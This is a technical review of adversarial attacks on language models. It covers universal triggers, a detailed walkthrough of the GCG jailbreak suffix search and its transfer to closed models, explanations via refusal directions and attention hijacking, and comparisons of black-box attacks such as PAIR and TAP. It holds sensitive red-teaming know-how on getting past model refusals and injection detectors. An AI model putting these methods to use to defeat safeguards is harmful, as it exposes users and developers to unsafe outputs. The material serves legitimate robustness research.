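$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{Y},\, x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid t, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\big)$$

This loss also falls as the target tokens become more likely, but it weights them differently from the usual negative log probability. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the usual loss by 0.69 and this one by only 0.01. A single improbable word in a target sentence, which can dominate the usual loss, therefore has little effect on this one.

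### Sentiment and sentence pairs

The first experiments used sentences from film reviews and a small neural network that labelled them positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues banned words that express sentiment, since a trigger such as "awful" would prove little. Placing three apparently unrelated words at the front of positive reviews cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different three-word trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

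*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small replication without the ban, reports a trigger that reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, but it consisted of openly negative words such as "lifeless". Drawing candidates at random and keeping those with the lowest loss reduced accuracy to 11.3%, so the gradient added little in this easy case. Stepping along the gradient and rounding to the nearest word reduced it only to 68.0%, while writing "bad bad bad" reduced it to 37.8%.

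Newer classifiers have the same weakness. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that five tokens reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4% for DistilBERT, a later and stronger type of network. In 2026 Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised a trigger on 50 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model will read. The trigger made a popular detector label the vast majority of unseen injections as harmless.

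Wallace and colleagues then turned to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word in front of the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%, averaged over three models. With the word "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Some of the errors are debatable, since "nobody" may change what the hypothesis means, and the experiment still counted the original label as correct.

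The search used the gradients of only two of the three models. The third, which used a different kind of embedding, did no better. Each of the five best words reduced its accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to about 1% or less. However, all three models were trained on the same dataset, and that dataset explained much of the result.

Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each word in the hypotheses went with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

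$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{class})}$$

The PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as they would by chance. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all pairs are contradictions. By chance, 0.33% of pairs would have both. If 0.9% actually do, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

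"Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word for contradiction, and most other trigger words ranked near the top for the label they produced. The researchers then chose words by PMI alone, without a gradient. Putting "no" in front of entailment hypotheses reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. The models had learned which words tend to accompany a label, and anyone with the training data could have found effective triggers by counting how often each word appeared with each label.

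Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by about 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspected that another shortcut explained the difference. Models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap for every pair.

### False answers in reading comprehension

SQuAD is a dataset of reading comprehension questions about paragraphs of text. Wallace and colleagues chose one false answer for each of four question types and searched for words to put around it to form a trigger. They ran the search on 2,000 examples against the BiDAF model, then added the triggers to other paragraphs. An attack succeeded only if the model's answer matched the false one exactly. They also tested the triggers on three models that the search had not used: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF with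 different embeddings.

| Question type | False answer | Answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | a phrase about killing people | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | "donald trump" | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | "january 2014" | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | "new york" | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

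The surrounding words matter, since the false answer alone succeeded much less often on BiDAF. They also work with other answers. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" without a new search gave a success rate of 49.2%.

The triggers transferred unevenly between models. Running the search on two BiDAF models at once usually helped, and raised the "where" trigger's success rate on the ELMo version from 5.9% to 30.7%. Removing some of the words around the "why" answer raised success on that version from 49.7% to 72.9%. But the researchers queried the ELMo model itself to find the best shortened trigger, so the 72.9% figure includes some black-box searching on the target.

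Word counts explain less here than they did for SNLI. "Because" is the word most typical of the text just before answers to "why" questions, but triggers built from such words did only slightly better overall than the false answer alone. The researchers also cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". With these shortened questions, the triggers succeeded on BiDAF every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model was largely selecting text of the right type, such as a date, in a context that resembled an answer's.

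### Steering GPT-2

In the last experiment, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produce racist text. They first used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as user inputs, then found that thirty racist statements they had written themselves, averaging ten tokens each, worked about as well with no user inputs. The search produced a nonsensical six-token trigger.

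The researchers sampled 100 continuations of the trigger and labelled them by hand. They judged 63% explicitly racist, and 98% either offensive or about race. One of the six tokens names an ethnic group, so they tested that token alone, and only 2% of 100 samples were explicitly racist. The same trigger worked on the version with 345 million parameters, where 58% of samples were explicitly racist. These samples had no user text after the trigger, so the percentages don't measure how often it works with user text, though the paper shows examples where it did.

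Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, repeated the trigger search with the same settings on other topics. They generated 50 triggers for each topic and stance, and sampled 20 texts from each trigger. When the target statements claimed that the Earth is flat, an average of 17% of the texts were about the shape of the Earth, but the best trigger reached 75%. For vaccination, the average was between 83% and 88%, depending on the stance of the target statements. Stance was harder to control than topic, and triggers about vaccines tended to produce text against vaccination even when the target statements supported it.

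### Models with nothing to unlearn

None of these models was aligned in the later sense. The classifiers and reading comprehension models had no rules about what to refuse, and GPT-2 was a base model that nobody had trained to withhold racist text. The trigger made such text much more likely, but GPT-2 had no unlearned behaviour to recover.

Wallace and colleagues showed that a gradient search can find a short, fixed sequence that controls a model's output on many inputs, and that the sequence can also work on related models. They did not show that such a sequence could overcome a refusal. In the GPT-2 samples they counted, the trigger also came directly before the output, where users of an assistant cannot place text because of the chat template. A "universal" trigger may also fail on some models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later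 found that triggers optimised on aligned models transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured an 8% success rate against the aligned Vicuna using ARCA, a search method that they describe as a generalisation of both HotFlip and the 2019 trigger search. In the same test, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on a LLaMA model trained to chat but not to refuse. On a set of test cases known to have a working prompt, however, it solved only 11.1% with GPT-2. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which kept the first-order estimate that AutoPrompt also used but changed how the program picks candidates to test.

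## The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack and its transfer between models

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a suffix that makes an aligned model answer a request it would normally refuse. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already tried to make the model begin its reply affirmatively, and AutoPrompt already used gradients to shortlist tokens. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which combined these ideas and ran a single search over many requests and several models.

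GCG made Vicuna output the exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 8% in Carlini and colleagues' earlier test, which used a different set of strings.

### One step of the search

Suppose the request is for a rude limerick about a teapot, and the target is a reply that opens with "Sure, here is a rude limerick about a teapot". The program places 20 arbitrary tokens, such as exclamation marks, after the request. It then repeats the following steps 500 times:

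1. It runs the model forwards and backwards once, which gives the gradient of the loss at all 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, it ranks the vocabulary with the first-order estimate and keeps the 256 most promising tokens.
3. It makes 512 copies of the current suffix. In each copy, it picks a position at random and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on every copy and measures the actual loss.
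5. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

The program treats all 256 shortlisted tokens at a position alike. This probably does little harm, because a token's rank within such a shortlist poorly predicts the true change in loss.

The published algorithm never compares the best copy with the suffix it came from. If all 512 copies are worse, the program continues from the best of them and the loss rises. This may help it escape a local minimum, but the last suffix of a run is not always the best one, so a tester should save the suffix with the lowest loss during the run.

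### The cost of a run

With 20 positions and 256 tokens for each, the shortlists contain 5,120 possible swaps. GCG tests a tenth of them. The table compares this with more thorough searches, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Swaps tested | Per step | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at every position | 1,000,000 | 500 million |
| Every shortlisted swap | 5,120 | 2.56 million |
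| GCG's random sample | 512 | 256,000 |

A run on one request and one model therefore needs about 256,000 forward evaluations, plus 500 gradient computations. The sample includes any particular swap only about 9.5% of the time, so the program usually misses the best one. On average, the best swap in the sample ranks about tenth out of the 5,120.

A search over several requests takes more computation, because the program has to run every candidate suffix on each request. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, searched for a suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat using 20 requests and 128 swaps per step. The search took 471 minutes on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

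### The difference from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps and then measures their actual loss. But it chooses one position before each step and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps throughout the suffix and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step, and GCG did far better on the harder tasks.

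They do not explain why the effect is so large, but repeated swaps account for some of it. AutoPrompt chooses from at most 256 different swaps at one position, so a batch of 512 must contain repeats. GCG draws its 512 from 5,120 possible swaps, so about 487 of them are different on average.

AutoPrompt can also waste a step on a position that already holds a good token. Suppose the teapot suffix has three tokens and a loss of 4.71, and the shortlist for each position contains two candidates. These invented figures give the loss after each swap:

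| Position | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

If AutoPrompt picks position 1, both swaps make things worse. Its best result is 4.9, 4.6 or 3.2, depending on the position, and these average 4.23. The better of two different swaps drawn at random from all six averages 4.15. The gap is small in this example, but a real GCG step tests about 25 swaps at each of 20 positions, so it will probably include some positions where a change helps.

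### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, the program uses several requests, each with its own target opening, and adds up their losses. If $p$ is the suffix, $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request and $m_c$ requests are in use, the shortlist for position $i$ is

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \nabla_{e_{p_i}} \mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)} \oplus p\big)\Big)$$

where $e_{p_i}$ is the one-hot vector of the token at that position and $k$ is 256. The program then tests 512 swaps as before and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

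A second request might be for a rude limerick about an umbrella. One candidate suffix has a loss of 0.8 on the teapot request and 4.0 on the umbrella request, while another has losses of 1.5 and 1.9. The program keeps the second candidate because its total loss is lower (3.4 against 4.8), although it works less well on the teapot request.

The search starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using every request from the start. They also limited the size of each request's gradient before summing them, so that no single request dominated the shortlist.

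Adding the losses from several models works the same way if the models share a vocabulary. A gradient has one entry per token, so the entries of two models match only if the models use the same tokens. For this reason, Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling models with Llama 2. But the finished suffix is ordinary text, so it can be tried on a model with a different vocabulary.

Testing 256,000 candidate suffixes on all 25 requests takes 6.4 million evaluations on one model and 25.6 million on four. Actual runs take fewer because the attack adds the requests gradually.

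### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Two of the four methods compared, GBDA and PEZ, work in a continuous space. GBDA adjusts a probability distribution over the tokens at each position. PEZ adjusts embeddings, using gradients computed at the nearest real tokens, and rounds to real tokens at the end. Zou and colleagues ran 16 of these searches at once for each target and kept the best result. All four methods optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps.

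"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reports a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests in AdvBench. The universal test used one suffix, optimised on 25 requests and tried on 100 others.

| Model | Method | Exact string | Single request | Universal, requests used in search | Universal, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
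| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ hardly ever succeeded, as expected of methods that must convert a continuous solution back into tokens. GCG outperformed AutoPrompt mainly on exact strings and on Llama 2, where the task is harder.

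On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each one, yet, oddly, a single suffix for 25 requests worked on 88% of them. The 56% is an average over 100 searches, whereas the 88% comes from one suffix, which may have been a lucky one.

Meade and colleagues repeated the universal test with three suffixes per model, and their results suggest that luck affects how well a suffix works. On Llama 2, the best suffix worked on 59.7% of new requests, but the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points. On Vicuna, the best reached 93.3% and the average was 75.8%. A published rate for one suffix can therefore differ greatly from the rate for a suffix produced by another run of the same program.

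The new requests also resembled those used in the search. To build AdvBench, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand, then showed a model without refusal training five examples at a time and had it write ten more. This tends to produce variations on the same themes, such as the many bomb requests that Souly and colleagues later counted. The 84% on Llama 2 therefore measures success on similar requests more than on unfamiliar ones.

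### Transfer to closed models in 2023

For the transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight assistant. They tried the suffixes on 388 other requests and on models whose weights they did not have. The versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current products.

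| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |

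Each row reports results for a single prompt per request. The researchers also tried an ensemble, which counts a request as a success if any of the three short suffixes or the joined one works. This raised the rates to 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 47.9% for Claude Instant 1, 2.1% for Claude 2 (about eight of the 388 requests) and 66.0% for PaLM 2.

The PaLM 2 rates are also less comparable with the rest because each prompt had eight chances to succeed. If every request had the same chance of success on each reply, a rate of 36.1% after eight replies would correspond to about 5.4% after one reply. The ensemble allowed up to 32 replies.

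Joining the suffixes made the attack succeed much more often on GPT-3.5 but less often on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the long string of odd tokens and replied with a request for clarification.

The paper's text does not always match its tables. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the introduction gives success rates of up to 84%, a later passage gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. For eliciting exact strings from Llama 2, one passage gives 55% and the table gives 57%. The introduction lists three source models, but the experiments used two or four. The figures here come from the tables.

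Some of the best-known examples also involved human help. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked. The example for Claude 2 began with a word game that replaced key terms in the request. The researchers told the companies about the attack before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

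The suffixes also transferred to several open models, with success rates close to 100% on some and clearly lower on ChatGLM-6B. A high rate on Pythia-12B is not evidence of transfer, because simply instructing that model to start with "Sure, here's" already worked nearly every time.

### How reliably suffixes transfer

A longer search can reduce transfer. In the run on four models, success against closed models rose during the first half as the loss fell, then declined in the second half, when the loss improved only slightly. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the suffix came to rely on peculiarities of the source models.

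The suffix with the lowest loss may not be the one that transfers best. A tester could choose a suffix from earlier in the optimization by checking how well each one works on the target, but those checks are queries to the target and should be included in the reported query budget. Checking the suffixes on a different model avoids these extra queries.

Meade and colleagues tested transfer more systematically. They optimised three suffixes on each of the same three groups of source models and tried them on 13 open models. They reported how much each suffix raised the success rate over the bare requests, using Llama Guard to judge success.

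Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but none did so consistently. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling. Llama Guard missed 61% of successes in Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. But it would probably have detected some successes if transfer had been common.

Developers had trained the models that resisted on preferences between responses, while the models that gave way had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example replies. Direct attacks showed the same divide. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat itself raised the attack success rate by only 4 points on average. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions in either direction.

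To examine the divide, Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused almost as well as the original on requests without an attack suffix, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them across five test sets, compared with 0% for the original. Yet GCG suffixes broke the copy within a few steps, while the original took much longer to break. Vicuna and Guanaco, the source models of the 2023 experiments, also learned by imitation.

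The same researchers did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They found that most GCG runs fail to produce a widely transferable suffix, though they do not deny that such suffixes exist.

Suffixes generalised much better across requests than across models, so a suffix that works on many requests to one model can fail on another. For models trained by imitation, suffixes optimised on 25 AdvBench requests also worked on other test sets, including ones on hate speech and controversial topics.

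### Why suffixes transfer

GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable of the closed models in 2023. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why the attack transferred so well. In research on images, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. If they are right, GPT-4 and Claude 2 may have had lower attack success rates because they had less in common with Vicuna, rather than because they were more robust.

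The researchers proposed testing the idea with copies of other models, and they optimised a suffix on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs. This suffix had the highest average success on a group of closed models. But the idea predicts an advantage on Claude in particular, so an average over the group does not really test it.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that strong jailbreaks transferred more often between models whose internal representations of text were similar. The researchers also used distillation to make one model more like a target. Attacks developed on the distilled model then transferred better to the target than attacks developed on the original model. A tester without access to a target's weights could use this method to improve an attack, but would need many of the target's replies.

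Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict whether a suffix transfers. For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests.

Their main measure uses a refusal direction. To find it, they averaged a model's internal activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones:

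$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harm}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $v$ to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting $v$ makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones. The suffix push is how far a suffix moves the activations away from refusal, $\langle a^{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a^{\text{request+suffix}}, v\rangle$.

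A larger push was associated with more transfer between requests on all four models. When the push rose by one standard deviation and the other measures stayed at their averages, the odds of success rose about 21-fold on Qwen 2.5 3B and about threefold on Llama 3.2 1B. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of transfer. Suffixes may work across different topics because they act on the model's tendency to refuse, so the subject of the request matters less.

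There is less evidence about transfer between models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen better than suffixes from Qwen transferred to Llama 3.2. The push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 for the analysis to find a significant effect. Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best version raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports a causal role for the push, but transfer between requests remained very rare.

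In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how jailbreak suffixes work. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

Attention is the only component of a language model that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the chat template's last tokens, which open the assistant's turn, jailbreaks that had succeeded almost always failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. The researchers also copied the attention outputs at those template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

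The suffix does more than make the model write "Sure". Even when the researchers began the model's reply with agreement themselves, blocking the same route stopped most of the attacks that otherwise worked.

They then measured how much of the information reaching the last template token comes from the suffix. If $Y$ is the total attention output at that token in some layer and $Y_{\text{adv}}$ is the part from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

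$$D = \frac{\langle Y_{\text{adv}}, Y \rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

and the dominance scores of all the input tokens add up to 1. Suppose the total is $(3, 4)$ and the suffix contributes $(3, 3)$. The suffix's dominance is then $21/25$, or 0.84, which leaves 0.16 for everything else, including the request.

GCG suffixes had at least 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same position, including hand-written jailbreaks, and in some layers the request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the strongest layer. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding, since a request that contributes so little is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

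Two interventions suggest that dominance helps cause universality. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded attention to the suffix during the search, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they weakened the strongest connections from the user's message to the template tokens, the success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2. They did not optimise new suffixes against the modified model, so the second test does not cover attackers who adapt to the change.

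Neither explanation settles why a suffix should work on a different model. Models with similar training may refuse in similar ways, and a suffix that overwhelms attention in one may do so in another. Readable instructions in a suffix could also help it transfer, since any model that understands English could follow them. Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes contained fragments resembling an instruction to repeat the request after the word "Sure", and that searches over several requests and models seemed to produce such fragments more often.

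### Transfer since 2023

A suffix found on one model can also be the starting point for a search on another. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) noticed that GCG makes the slowest progress on the first token of the target, which determines whether the response begins by agreeing or apologising. They therefore split the search into two stages. The first stage looks only for a suffix that makes the model begin with an agreeing token, and the second continues from that suffix with the full opening as its target. The two stages can run on different models.

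On Llama 2, plain GCG succeeded on 19.5% of HarmBench test requests, and suffixes optimised on several models succeeded on 15.9%. Running the first stage on another model and the second on Llama 2 did better, with a rate of 25% to 30% within the same 500 steps, and running both stages on Llama 2 reached 39.0%. Plain GCG's rate here is far below the 84% on AdvBench, but HarmBench uses different requests and a stricter judge.

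Few results exist for plain GCG on closed models from 2025 or later. Xiao and colleagues tested suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 HarmBench requests, repeating each search with three random seeds. The average success rate was 44.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model from 2025, and 43.3% on a 2024 version of GPT-3.5. Among open models, it ranged from 5.8% on Gemma-7B to 79.0% on Mistral-7B. Their improved search raised the rates to 56.7% on Gemini and 80.5% on GPT-3.5.

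The suffix may not be responsible for these figures, which look like strong transfer from a 2023 model to a much newer one. Every prompt also contained a plain instruction to start the response with the target opening and "Step 1". Xiao and colleagues do not report how often that instruction works without an optimised suffix.

The paper's other results suggest that the shared instruction may account for much of the success on Gemini. Across three basic search methods and two source models, the six success rates ranged from 23.5% to 71.5% on the source models, but only from 41.7% to 47.0% on Gemini. Such similar rates on Gemini would make sense if most of the success came from the shared instruction and the optimised suffixes added little. Running the instruction alone on the same 200 requests would show how much the suffixes add. The paper's second set of results also needs caution, because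 a caption describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

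## Choosing a search method

GCG needs a model's weights, and the suffixes it finds rarely make sense to a reader. A tester who can only reach the model through a paid interface, or who wants to know what an ordinary user might type, needs another method. The table compares the main families of methods.

| Family | Access needed | Main cost | Prompt | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights and gradients | Hundreds of model runs per step | Gibberish | Gets stuck where no single swap helps |
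| Continuous relaxation | Weights and gradients | Repeated gradient computations | Gibberish | Loses its gains on conversion to real tokens |
| Random and genetic search | Token probabilities, or a judge's score for each reply | Many queries | Often gibberish | Makes little progress on unlikely targets |
| Rewriting by a second language model | Replies only | Calls to attacker, target and judge | Readable | Drifts from the request or repeats itself |
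| Trained attacker model | Replies only | Training, after which prompts are cheap | Usually readable | Produces variations on what earned reward in training |

### Searching over tokens

Gradient searches use the first-order estimate to shortlist token swaps, then measure the real loss. MAC and PAL, both from 2024, are variants of GCG. MAC adds momentum by combining each new gradient with those from earlier steps, so one misleading gradient has less effect on the shortlist. PAL samples candidates differently. It can attack a closed model using gradients from an open-weight one, but it also works on a single open-weight model.

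GBDA and PEZ use continuous relaxation, which lets a position in the trigger hold a blend of tokens, such as 70% "teapot" and 30% "kettle", until the program converts the result to real tokens. A later method, ADC, gradually pushes the blends towards single tokens during the search.

Random search changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. Genetic search keeps a population of prompts, combines parts of the better ones, adds random changes and drops the worst. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes one genetic search for universal jailbreaks as a black-box version of Zou and colleagues' method.

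Neither method needs gradients, but both need a score for comparing prompts. If the interface returns log-probabilities, the program can use the probability that the reply starts with "Sure". Otherwise, a judge model has to score each reply. If every early reply is a refusal that scores zero, the scores don't show which changes helped.

### Letting a language model write the prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, which uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacker uses the prompt, reply and score to write a new prompt. To get a rude limerick about a teapot, the attacker might start with a request for a comic poem. If the target writes a kind one, the attacker might then try a request for the lines of a pantomime villain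 who hates teapots.

TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), adds branching and pruning to PAIR, which makes only one revision per prompt. Suppose TAP keeps up to five prompts and the attacker writes three revisions of each. An evaluator model discards six of the 15 revisions before the target sees them, the target answers the other nine, and the best five go into the next round. In the paper's experiments, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

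The attacker model writes prompts in ordinary language, so a reader can often see why one worked. But Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that this kind of search can only find prompts that the attacker model would write. It would probably never try the odd token sequences that GCG finds.

Other researchers train the attacker instead of only instructing it. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained attacker can write prompts for many requests without a new search for each. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that accepts new goals in plain language, including goals that had no scoring program during training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker for conversations, which explores several possible continuations at each turn and is rewarded if the target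 eventually complies.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training against a relatively strong target, GPT-4.1, produced attackers that worked better on unseen models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender models improve against each other. The paper compares the attacker with prompted frontier models and human testers on new tasks involving planted instructions, and calls it state of the art.

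### Counting the cost

The most efficient method depends on what the tester counts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the PAIR paper, reports that PAIR needs more than 250 times fewer queries than GCG. But a PAIR query generates a whole reply and also requires calls to the attacker and the judge, while a GCG query usually computes only the loss of a short target.

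Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. They estimate the cost of running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens as

$$C \approx 2NL$$

Running a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 tokens takes 1.4 trillion operations. A GCG step with 128 candidates takes about 183 trillion if the gradient is counted as three more runs, while writing a reply of 250 tokens takes only 3.5 trillion. To succeed on half of HarmBench with Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request. PAIR needed 39 trillion, about a tenth as many, and choosing hand-written templates at random needed 23 trillion.

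For a closed model, access to the target may be the main constraint, since companies limit the number of calls and may suspend accounts that make suspicious ones. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, allowing each attack the same number of calls to the target. The table shows some of the results after at most 100 calls per request.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average over five models |
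|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (random variants of the request) | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 29.5% | 29.5% | 27.7% |

The ranking depends on the call budget and the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but was behind after 100. TAP did much better on GPT-4o and much worse on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. A set of eight fixed templates averaged 90.7%, more than any of the four methods in the table.

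PAIR and TAP might have done much better with a frontier model as the attacker. He et al. used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and repeated the test only with another small model, so their results only show how these methods perform with small attackers.

Some evidence suggests that readable prompts work better against stronger targets. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), PAIR, which writes readable prompts, jailbroke GPT-4.1 in fewer rounds than an attack that changed only a suffix. However, PAIR made more parallel attempts per round, so the comparison doesn't show that it needed fewer attempts in total.

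### Fourteen optimisers with equal computation

Most papers that introduce an optimiser, the part of the program that searches for the trigger, test it on their own choice of models, targets and budgets. In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif used their TROPT software to compare 14 optimisers under the same conditions. They ran each optimiser 180 times, covering four open-weight models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, 15 harmful instructions and three random seeds. Each run could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run.

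For each run, they ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks.

| Optimiser | Uses gradients | Candidates per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Yes | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Yes | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | No | 32 | about 5 |

Two mean ranks had to differ by at least 1.48 for the difference to be significant. PAL was the only optimiser that significantly beat GCG. MAC's lead over GCG and GCG's lead over RAL were not significant.

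RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, so it shortlists candidates at random. It nearly matched GCG because every search of this kind also measures the real loss of its candidates, and RAL used its whole compute budget for this. With equal computation, PAL could take roughly four times as many steps as GCG, so its advantage may come partly from testing fewer candidates per step, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

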